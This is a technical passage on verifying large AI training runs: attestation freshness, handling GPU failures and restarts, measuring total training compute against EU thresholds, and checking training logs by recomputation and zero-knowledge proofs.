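A device report describes the device's state at one moment. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this state can change immediately after the device produces its evidence, so the verifier has to decide how old a report it will accept. A new report may also contain old values, because a device can measure its firmware when it boots and sign the result weeks later, when a verifier asks.

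RFC 9334 lists three ways to establish when a device signed its evidence. A timestamp is the easiest to store, but it requires a clock the prover can't change, and many TEEs rely on a clock outside the protected area. A separate nonce for each device avoids the need for a clock, but the verifier then has to create and track 43,008 nonces per round. The third option is an epoch identifier, a value a separate service sends to all devices at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest value in its report, and the verifier only has to remember the last few.

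The epoch method suits a large run. IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft standard, defines formats for epoch values, including some that resemble nonces. In Intel's sample output, two GPUs already sign the same nonce, so GPUs could probably use a shared value without new firmware. The drawback is less exact timing. If each value is valid for ten minutes, a GPU could sign its report in the first minute and leave its approved state for the other nine.

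Most of the schemes in Ahmadi and colleagues' review fail to establish that all the devices were healthy at the same time. The review also describes malware that erases itself before each measurement and returns afterwards. A prover could similarly restore its GPUs to their approved state just before every hourly round.

Unpredictable timing makes it much harder to hide a GPU that repeatedly leaves its approved state between checks. Suppose the verifier challenges every GPU once an hour, at a random minute, and one GPU spends ten minutes a day in an unapproved state. The verifier has a one-in-six chance of catching it on any given day and a better than 99.9% chance of catching it at least once over 54 days. A prover that needs only one such ten-minute period still has a five-in-six chance of avoiding detection.

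Connection keys can provide some evidence about what happened between rounds. A GPU can't load different firmware without a reset, which should also destroy these keys. If the same keys are still in use at the next round and no software could have copied them, the GPU has probably kept the same firmware throughout. This doesn't show that the training program stayed the same, because it can change without a reset.

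In *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure themselves on a schedule and a verifier collects the results later. The schedule can stagger the measurements so that only a few devices are busy with attestation at once. That is useful for sensors but possibly bad for training, where thousands of GPUs wait for the slowest one. If producing a report slows a GPU even briefly, staggered reports would delay the run repeatedly. An operator would probably prefer to attest all the GPUs at once while the run saves a checkpoint (a stored copy of its state), but the prover controls when checkpoints happen.

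### How often the members change

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta planned 47 of them, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148, and problems with the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. (The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

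Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If it had replaced one server each time, it would have replaced about 330 servers, or six a day, and a list of the run's servers made on the first day would soon have been out of date.

Meta's hardware has since become more reliable, but its clusters have grown. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 data. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. The smaller job's rate would predict only one about every 50 minutes, if each server holds eight GPUs.

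*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from ByteRobust, a system for keeping large training jobs running. Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust detected 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one. This rate isn't comparable to Meta's, because Meta counted only interruptions to the job. Both sets of figures suggest that a verifier will regularly find reports missing or unusual even when the cluster's operator is honest.

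Re-attestation has to be quick and mostly automatic. One extra minute for each of the 466 interruptions would add less than eight hours to the 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about 0.6%. If failures came every 18 minutes, an extra minute each time would take up more than 5% of the run. If people took half an hour to approve each restart, nearly the time they took for the single computation in OpenMined's 2024 pilot, the Llama 3 run would have lost almost ten days. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in that period.

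### Replacing a server and restarting the run

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a simple way to handle failures on a much smaller cluster. Its developers trained on 60 eight-GPU servers and kept four more as spares. When a server failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted the whole job from the latest checkpoint. In an attested run, the replacement would involve a few more steps:

1. The operator records which server is leaving and why.
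2. The remaining servers delete the keys they shared with it.
3. The verifier checks all 21 devices in the replacement and compares their identifiers with the list of enrolled chips.
4. The replacement sets up new keys with its neighbours.
5. It loads a checkpoint whose hash matches one already in the run record.
6. The verifier adds the new membership to the record, and training resumes.

The operator can save time by attesting the spares in advance. But it could also use idle spares for undeclared computing, so the verifier needs to know what they run while on standby. With the same proportion of spares as K2, the example run would have about 137 spare servers containing nearly 1,100 GPUs, enough for eight more copies of the model.

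Checking the checkpoint is just as important, because a restart gives the prover an easy opportunity to load weights that another cluster has trained further. In an ordinary restart, the step number returns to an earlier value and the hash of the weights matches the one recorded for that step. The prover needs to explain a jump forward or an unfamiliar hash.

On the largest clusters, the run may continue when a GPU fails. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Their system divides the cluster into copies of the model that each use thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its copy goes offline and the rest continue. The recovering copy fetches the current weights directly from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This raises useful training time to 80%.

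It also complicates the run record. A normal step in that system takes about 20 seconds, so an hourly round covers about 180 steps, and the membership might change three times in that time. The record would have to show which copies contributed to each step. The verifier would also have to finish checking a replacement server before the other GPUs sent it the weights.

Swarm schemes often treat a long silence as a sign of attack. In some of the schemes that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, devices send regular signals called heartbeats, and one that stays silent long enough for someone to have opened it counts as compromised. In a training cluster, this rule would treat every server sent away for repair as compromised. A more practical rule would require a full attestation, and perhaps a physical inspection, before a chip returned.

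The verifier also has to track chips that leave for good, because a broken GPU and a working GPU that the prover moved to a secret cluster both stop sending reports. Inspectors could ask to see the broken GPUs. NVIDIA says it can repair faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs without replacing the GPU, so some chips that leave with memory faults should come back with the same identity.

### Updates, revoked certificates and outages

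Several routine events can make a healthy cluster fail attestation. A verifier can often tell them apart by how many devices fail and which check they fail.

| Event | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A server leaves | Its 21 reports stop together | Record the reason and delete its keys |
| A server joins | New identifiers appear | Check enrolment and attest it before it receives weights |
| The run restarts | The step number goes back | Match the checkpoint to an earlier entry |
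| Firmware changes | New measurements and a new attestation key, but the same device identity | Check the new version and set a deadline for replacing the old one |
| The manufacturer revokes a device's certificate | The certificate check fails for one device or a batch | Remove the devices and re-examine earlier rounds |
| A certificate for reference values expires | Every device with that version fails at once | Get newly signed reference values |
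| The verification service fails | No results arrive, although the devices still answer | Keep the reports and check them later |

A GPU's attestation key depends on its firmware, so a verifier that identified GPUs by this key would mistake an updated GPU for a new one. The certificate for the key built in at the factory stays the same, so the record should contain both this certificate and the attestation key. During a gradual update, the verifier also has to accept two firmware versions for a limited time.

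Certificates can expire even when nothing is wrong with a chip. In Intel's sample output, the certificates behind the GPUs' reports last until the year 9999, but those behind the reference values expire in October and December 2027. If NVIDIA didn't renew them in time, thousands of GPUs could fail attestation in the same round. Revocation usually calls for more caution than expiry, because the manufacturer may have learned that someone extracted a key or that the firmware has a serious flaw.

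An outage forces the verifier to choose between stopping the run and leaving a gap in the evidence. Stopping the example run would waste 16,384 GPU-hours every hour. But if training may continue unchecked, a prover could cut the connection whenever it wanted to avoid being observed. RFC 9334 allows a service other than the verifier to distribute epoch values, which reduces this problem. As long as the values keep arriving, the devices can keep signing dated reports, and the verifier can check the backlog when it returns. If the values stop as well, later reports can't show what state the devices were in during the gap. The rules for the run should therefore set a maximum length for such gaps before training begins.

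## Measuring the total compute of a run

A run record can show which GPUs took part in a training run and for how long, but the rules that single out frontier models depend on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A GPU in confidential mode doesn't report how many it has performed, so a verifier has to estimate or measure the total some other way.

### What the rules count

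The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks. In the US, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both regimes relied on developers to report their own figures.

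As of 27 July 2026, the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still set the EU threshold at 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current one would capture too many models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

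The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what belongs in the total. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning by the developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
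| Training any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges in | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
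| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

A meter that counted every operation on a cluster would overstate the legal total, and one that covered only the main training job could understate it.

Further training by the same developer counts toward the same model's total compute. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

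Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer could therefore report 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, when the true total was almost 1.3×10^25. This tolerance makes sense for a company that has to estimate its compute before training ends. A treaty with a fixed cap would have to specify whether the cap applied to the estimate or to the top of its error range.

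### Two ways to estimate the total

For a model in which every token passes through every weight, the guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per weight per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

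The formula needs adjusting for models with many specialised sub-networks, because each token uses only some of the parameters. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Counting the full trillion would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 30.

The formula also leaves out attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Including attention would increase the formula's result by a fraction roughly equal to the sequence length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for sequences of 8,192 tokens but about 67% for sequences of 131,072. The guidelines allow developers to ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the sequence length. This condition was probably meant to use the model's width instead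 of the number of parameters, since practically every language model meets it as written.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training achieves. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, and an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The two methods agree if average utilisation was about 35%. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its main training configurations, so the GPU-hours probably include some restarts, idle time or other work.

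A modest error in utilisation can push a compute estimate outside the permitted margin. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. Applied to Meta's GPU-hours, that would give 5.5×10^25 FLOP. The true figure is about 31% lower, which puts the estimate just outside that margin.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that regulators can look for discrepancies. This would catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest developer could choose a utilisation figure that made the estimates agree. A developer with a run identical to Meta's could declare half the tokens and 17% utilisation, and both methods would give 1.9×10^25 FLOP. A regulator might find 17% suspiciously low, but would have no measurement to disprove it.

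### What attested chip-hours establish

Attestation can replace the developer's figure for chip-hours with one the verifier has checked. The verifier counts the time from when each GPU joins the run until it leaves, including any gaps between reports. It still doesn't know the utilisation, so the only safe assumption is 100%. For Meta's run, that gives:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations a second ≈ 1.1×10^26 FLOP

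This ceiling is nearly three times the actual figure. It is also above 10^26, so chip-hours alone couldn't prove that the same run had stayed below a 10^26 cap, even though it used only 38% of the permitted compute. For chip-hours to be enough, the run would have to use fewer than about 28 million H100-hours, or 71 days on 16,384 GPUs. The equivalent limit for the EU's threshold is 2.8 million H100-hours, which the same cluster would reach in about a week.

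Chip-hours are more useful for showing that a small run is small. They can't establish a minimum, because attested GPUs may have been idle.

The ceiling also depends on the number format. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit FP8 format, which raises the ceiling to 2.2×10^26 FLOP, nearly six times the actual figure. A GPU's device report doesn't show which format the training program uses, so a verifier with no other evidence has to assume the fastest. The problem is worse on a B200, whose 4-bit peak is about four times its 16-bit peak.

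Confidential computing further widens the gap between the chip's theoretical peak and the compute actually used, because it slows training without lowering the peak. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the dense model ran at about 28% of a B200's 16-bit peak without confidential mode. Confidential mode made each training step 13% longer, which would reduce that to about 25%, so the 16-bit ceiling would be about four times the compute actually used.

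### Why a GPU doesn't report its own total

Unlike the firmware and settings in a device report, a running total of operations has no approved value to match, so NVIDIA would have to add it as a separate signed field.

Some of the hardware needed to measure a run's total compute already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing a RAND analysis, reports that H100s have counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. But full confidential mode disables these performance counters to protect customers from spying.

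Other ways to observe the GPU's work are limited too. Asad and Grunseid found that in confidential mode, the standard function for timing work on the GPU can return negative values. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a server's remote management processor, which can normally read performance counters, gets only basic information about the GPU's health.

NVIDIA's development mode leaves the counters on, but using it for the whole run wouldn't solve the problem, because the readings would reach the verifier through the prover's software, which could change them. Development mode also lacks some of the protection that confidential mode provides.

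Metering may be easier to reconcile with secrecy than it seems, because a verifier could manage with one compute total per hour, while a spy would want detailed readings many times a second. Firmware could keep the detailed counters hidden and release only the signed total, which would reveal much less about the model.

### Counting in the training software

The option that needs the least new hardware is to have the training program keep the count:

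1. The verifier reviews the program and records the hash of the virtual machine that contains it.
2. At each training step, the program multiplies the number of tokens by the operations needed per token and adds the result to a running total.
3. At regular intervals, the processor's TEE signs a report that includes the total, the step number and a hash of the current weights.
4. The verifier adds the signed report to the run record and checks that the total and step number follow from the previous entry.

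Ordinary training software already logs its steps and tokens, so the counter would be easy to write. It is harder to show that the count is accurate. The verifier has to trust the processor's TEE, the GPU's isolation and all the software in the virtual machine, most of which the prover chose.

The total is also calculated from the declared model and batch size rather than measured from what the GPU did. If the program secretly processed extra tokens or trained a second model, the log could omit that work. Recomputing a sample of the logged steps could show whether they match the declared training, but it wouldn't reveal unlogged work.

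No public prototype, including AICert, appears to combine attested training on many servers with a signed compute total.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose putting the running total inside a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations. Each step's proof then adds that step's compute to the previous total:

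total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

If the new total exceeds the maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof. The operations in each step follow from a private description of the model, which the developer also commits to in advance. A regulator could therefore check the total without learning the model's design.

The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They haven't built the system. Their riskiest step, proving the backward pass in this way for a model with at least a million parameters, hasn't been demonstrated yet. The current design also leaves out models with specialised sub-networks, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Frontier developers use at least the first two heavily.

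### Counting on the GPU

If the GPU's firmware signed a total from a hardware counter, the verifier wouldn't have to trust the training program's own count. The counter would measure all the arithmetic on the GPU, regardless of which program requested it, so the total would include any computation for a hidden second model.

The verifier would still have to trust NVIDIA's counter, firmware and signing key. Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest way to build an on-chip meter, but the weakest against a determined adversary. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. A meter for treaty verification would need protection against being reset, and would have to keep its total when the GPU restarts. It would also have to recognise different number formats and instruction types, because a single instruction can perform between one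 and many thousands of operations.

Even an accurate counter would include work that the EU's rules exclude. For example, training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. If it repeated the whole forward pass, the GPU would perform about eight operations per weight per token instead of six, and the counter would show a third more compute than the legal total. The verifier could use the higher figure as an upper bound on the legal total, but would need evidence from the software to subtract the excluded work.

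Ansari also describes a design by James Petrie that spreads the meter across the chip. Up to 10,000 small security blocks would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new licence to continue. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An inspector could limit total compute by controlling the licences, without reading a counter. Spreading out the blocks means there is no single part to disable, but it also leaves them exposed, without a shared tamper-proof enclosure.

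None of these on-chip meters has a working public prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough chips included it.

### Using a separate guarantee processor

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would measure compute with a separate guarantee processor instead of the AI chip itself, and enclose both chips in tamper-proof housing. The guarantee processor would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, use them to count operations, and sign the result. It could also enforce rules, such as stopping the AI chip at a compute limit.

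The main advantage is that the prover's rivals could help design the part they have to trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways to do this. States could review an existing open-source design, develop a new one together, or each supply a guarantee processor and require the outputs to match. Two rival blocs could then use the same device without trusting each other's processors, though both would still have to trust the enclosure.

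A factory could alter a trusted design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors monitor production and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be only 12% if the manufacturer had compromised 128 devices, enough to fill the sixteen servers through which a hidden copy of the example model could send its gradients. The inspectors would also have to recognise a compromised device when they examined it.

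The guarantee processor could miscount if it used a wrong figure for how much arithmetic an instruction triggers, or if someone opened the enclosure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance drops when all of a chip's communication passes through the processor. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, so the size of that drop could determine whether developers would accept the design.

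| Meter | What the verifier has to trust | What the meter could miscount | Public prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | The processor's TEE, the GPU's isolation and all the software in the virtual machine | Work that the program doesn't log | None for a multi-server run |
| GPU firmware | The chipmaker's counter, firmware and key | Work after a reset, unfamiliar instructions and operations that the rules exclude | None with signed totals |
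| Guarantee processor | Its design, manufacture and enclosure | Instructions it misinterprets and operations that the rules exclude | None |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification hardware to take six to ten years. They are promoting a competing approach, which could bias their estimate, but the development and deployment times that Ansari cites add up to a similar five and a half to eight years. A verifier that needs to measure a run's total compute sooner will have to rely on training software, with attested chip-hours as an upper limit.

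### Adding up restarts, branches and sites

Whichever meter the verifier uses, a frontier run produces many partial totals, because engineers restart the job, try different settings, create synthetic data and sometimes merge models. Adding up all these totals can count some work twice, while counting only the final model's own training can miss other work that contributed to it.

One solution is to divide the run into segments. Each segment's entry in the run record would contain:

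- a unique identifier
- hashes of the weights it started from and ended with
- the identities of the GPUs it used, with start and end times
- the operations it performed, separated into training, generating data and other work.

The hashes link the segments into a family tree for the final model. The verifier starts from the final weights, works back to the beginning of training and counts each segment once. If a segment starts from weights that no earlier entry accounts for, some of the model's training is missing from the record.

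A job that restarts from a checkpoint repeats some work. Suppose it saves a checkpoint at step 10,000, fails at step 10,100 and resumes from the checkpoint. The GPUs perform those 100 steps twice, but only the second attempt contributes to the final weights. The Commission doesn't say in its guidelines whether the lost attempt counts. If each of the 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training had wasted ten minutes of work, counting the lost work would add about 6% to the total. That is well within the EU's margin, but could matter under a strict cap. The record should therefore include both the total work performed and the work that led to the final model.

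It is harder to decide whether to count discarded branches. A developer might train ten versions of a model from the same checkpoint and release only the best. The guidelines exclude compute spent on failed research that only taught people something. But if a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines include the compute for all 100, because finding the best ones required generating the others. The same reasoning could apply to the nine rejected versions. The verifier should record every branch so that its compute can still be counted if a later decision about the rules requires it.

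Merging models can cause double counting. Suppose a developer spends 3.0×10^25 FLOP on a shared base model, trains two versions of it for another 0.4×10^25 each, and averages their weights. The correct total is 3.8×10^25. Adding the two versions' separate totals would give 6.8×10^25, which counts the base model twice.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives scores for them and learns from the results. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six. If a 405-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens and trained once on the best tenth, generation would take 8.1×10^23 FLOP and training 2.4×10^23. A formula that counts only training tokens would miss more than three-quarters of the total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about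 20% of DeepSeek's compute for its R1 reasoning model.

Developers often generate these tokens on separate GPUs, so the run record has to include those GPUs too. If the developer buys private synthetic data from another company, the guidelines' wording would include the compute used to generate it, even though that company's GPUs aren't in the record. The verifier would then need a signed compute total from that company, or have to estimate the compute from the number of tokens and the size of the model that produced them.

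When a run spans several sites, each site should log only the tokens that its own GPUs process, and no GPU should appear in two segments at the same time. If two data centres each train 64 copies of the example model, together they process about 16.8 million tokens per step. If both logged the whole batch, their combined total would be twice the true one. When each site logs only its own share, the verifier can add up the sites' totals and compare the sum with the ceiling from attested chip-hours. Neither the sum nor the ceiling would include work on undeclared chips.

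## Checking the declared training by recomputing samples

A verifier can test a training log by redoing some of its steps. It loads the weights recorded before a step, trains on the data recorded for that step, and compares the result with the weights recorded afterwards.

Recomputing samples could catch a hidden 129th copy of the model, which device reports can't. The copy's extra gradients would change the weights at every step, so recomputing any step from the declared data alone would give a different result. Recomputation can't reveal work that the prover never logged, such as training a second model.

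### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using recomputation to enforce rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the prover's storage, and keep a hash of them. The prover couldn't predict these moments, so it couldn't swap in fake weights beforehand. Shavit's example assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, or about 1,640 a day from 16,384 chips. Chipmakers would have to add the snapshot feature to their firmware.

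The prover also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of all this. Later, the verifier asks for the transcript for a particular snapshot and reruns the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. This rerun happens on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier never sees the model or the data.

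Redoing the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, but checking only samples makes forgery easier. Shavit borrowed the method from proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for showing who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to forge transcripts that passed its checks. A treaty verifier has a harder problem, because the prover has the real transcript and might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the training. Shavit suggested making the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights will result. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

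### How many steps to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of records are false. Checking 3,200 records then has a 96% probability of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 930,000 steps at its main batch size, so 3,200 checks would cover about 0.34% of the run.

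The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose. The prover therefore has to commit to its records first, and the choice has to depend on a value that nobody knew at the time of the commitment. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking training runs in scientific research, can use the hash of the next block on a public ledger as this value.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare violations. If only one of the 930,000 steps is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.34% chance of finding it, and one false step may be enough to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which the prover presents pieces of different runs as a single run. For example, it could train the model further on a hidden cluster and load the improved weights at step 100,000. Every step before and after the switch would recompute correctly. Baker and colleagues recommend running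 cheap tests on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combine such tests with retraining, which they reserve for a few suspicious segments because it takes so much compute.

Under this check, a record counts as false only if recomputing it gives a different answer. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest training program could overwrite the weights with values hidden in its training data. A verifier redoing the step would run the same program and get the same weights. The verifier therefore also has to inspect the program, for instance to check that every update has the mathematical form of gradient descent.

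### Why an honest step may not repeat exactly

GPUs round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Between 256 and 512, the bf16 format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a 32-bit format, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. Since many parts of a GPU work at once and finish in a varying order, two honest runs of the same step can produce slightly different weights.

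One response is to tolerate small differences. *SciCheck* compares the size of the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment, but a dishonest prover can make changes that stay within the tolerance. The other response is to make training deterministic, so that it gives exactly the same result every time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of determinism by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s:

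| Tokens per sequence | Normal step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time comes from the backward pass through attention. Llama 3.1 405B was trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the last row is the closest match.

The test didn't include tensor parallelism, which is harder to make deterministic. In separate measurements, the researchers found that all-reduces over NVLink stopped being repeatable above 128 megabytes. The activations for one sequence in the example run take up 268 megabytes. Two settings restored repeatability, but one cut bandwidth by 64% and the other by 89%. Even the faster setting would add about half a second, or about 8%, to each roughly six-second step of the example run on H100s, if none of the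 delay overlapped with other work. The researchers think a custom all-reduce with a fixed order of additions could avoid this, but they haven't built one.

Attestation may make the problem worse. The low-overhead deterministic setting in the eight-GPU test relies on the NVSwitches to do the additions, which they cannot do on Blackwell when NVLink is encrypted. A run that was both attested and deterministic would need another way to do them, and no one has published measurements of attestation and determinism together.

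Chips occasionally make arithmetic errors without warning, even when the software is deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Over the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, that would be roughly 300 to 3,000 errors. If each error affected a different step, 3,200 random checks would find between one and ten. A verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would probably accuse an honest developer. The researchers list distinguishing accidental errors from deliberate ones as an open problem.

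### A design that uses zero-knowledge proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check samples without a trusted cluster and without revealing the model. Their design works like this:

1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training step.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The prover trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the specification. The researchers call this the genesis proof.
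3. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors (arrays of numbers) in every layer: the layer's input and output, the three arrays that attention compares and combines, and attention's output. The prover publishes these hashes in a chain.
4. Monitoring devices on the network hash the messages between servers, which makes it harder for the prover to invent a run that never took place.
5. The verifier signs the end of the chain. Only then does it reveal a random seed that it committed to before training, which determines what it will check.
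6. The prover loads the stored weights and redoes the chosen steps on its own GPUs.
7. The prover generates a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the published hashes and follow the specification. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights, the data or the specification.

This zero-knowledge system would prove the bf16 operations that the GPUs performed, whereas earlier ones convert a model to simpler arithmetic and prove that version. Proving every operation would take far too much computation, so the verifier also samples within each step, checking 4,605 numbers from the result of each large matrix multiplication. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10^20.

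The specification can contain only operations from a fixed list, such as matrix multiplication and attention. That should make it harder to hide code that overwrites the weights.

Storage is a bigger problem. One copy of the 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps' worth takes up 81 terabytes. The researchers propose keeping a rolling store of this size, but at six seconds a step it would cover only the last ten minutes of training. Keeping the weights from every step would take about 750 petabytes. To check older steps without storing them all, either the prover has to recreate them by training again from a saved checkpoint, or the verifier has to reveal a new seed for each short window before the prover deletes its weights. The 81 terabytes also exclude the optimizer state, the extra numbers that methods such as Adam keep for each weight. Shavit notes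 that checkpoints should include it, because the verifier can't redo an update without it.

### Proving that the starting weights are untrained

The genesis proof shows that the run began with the weights the prover committed to, but not that those weights were untrained. A prover could do the first month of training on a hidden cluster, commit to the result as its "starting weights", and pass every later check.

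Shavit's remedy is to require the prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random number generator, so that the verifier can generate the same weights and compare hashes. A 32-byte seed is far too short to encode the results of a month's training, so the prover can't hide them in the 405 billion starting weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat proof of where the weights came from as a later addition. Such a proof would need exact rules for the generator, the rounding and the way the prover stores the numbers. It wouldn't help with a run that openly starts from an existing model, because the verifier would then need a record of that model's training too.

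### What the researchers measured and what they projected

The estimates for a 405-billion-parameter model assume a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% overhead | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, without tensor parallelism |
| Hashing six tensors per layer | 0.5–1.5% overhead | Projected; assumes a faster hashing program than one that adds 1.6–3.3% |
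| Storing weights from 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% of the budget | Calculated from the size of the model |
| Total for the training cluster | About 2–10% overhead | Adds the items above |
| Proving a sample of the work | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Projected from assumed proving speeds |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | The researchers' judgement |

If the tensor-parallel penalty were about 8%, the total would be closer to 10 to 18%, plus the slowdown from confidential mode.

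The $326,000 buys little certainty. It pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of between one and six layers, and ten checks of whole steps. If the prover altered one matrix multiplication in 1% of the steps, the ten whole-step checks would have about a 10% chance of including an altered step. Each step involves about 2,600 matrix multiplications, so the 10,000 single-operation checks would have only about a 4% chance of finding an altered one. A thousand whole-step checks would almost certainly include an altered step, but they would cost about $14 million.

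Proving a whole step could take even more computation than estimated, because the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens, whereas each step of the example run processed 16.8 million. Every number in a weight's gradient is a sum over all those tokens, so proving even one of these numbers for the full batch would take thousands of times more arithmetic than for 2,048 tokens. The verifier could sample parts of the batch instead, but would then be more likely to miss a small change.

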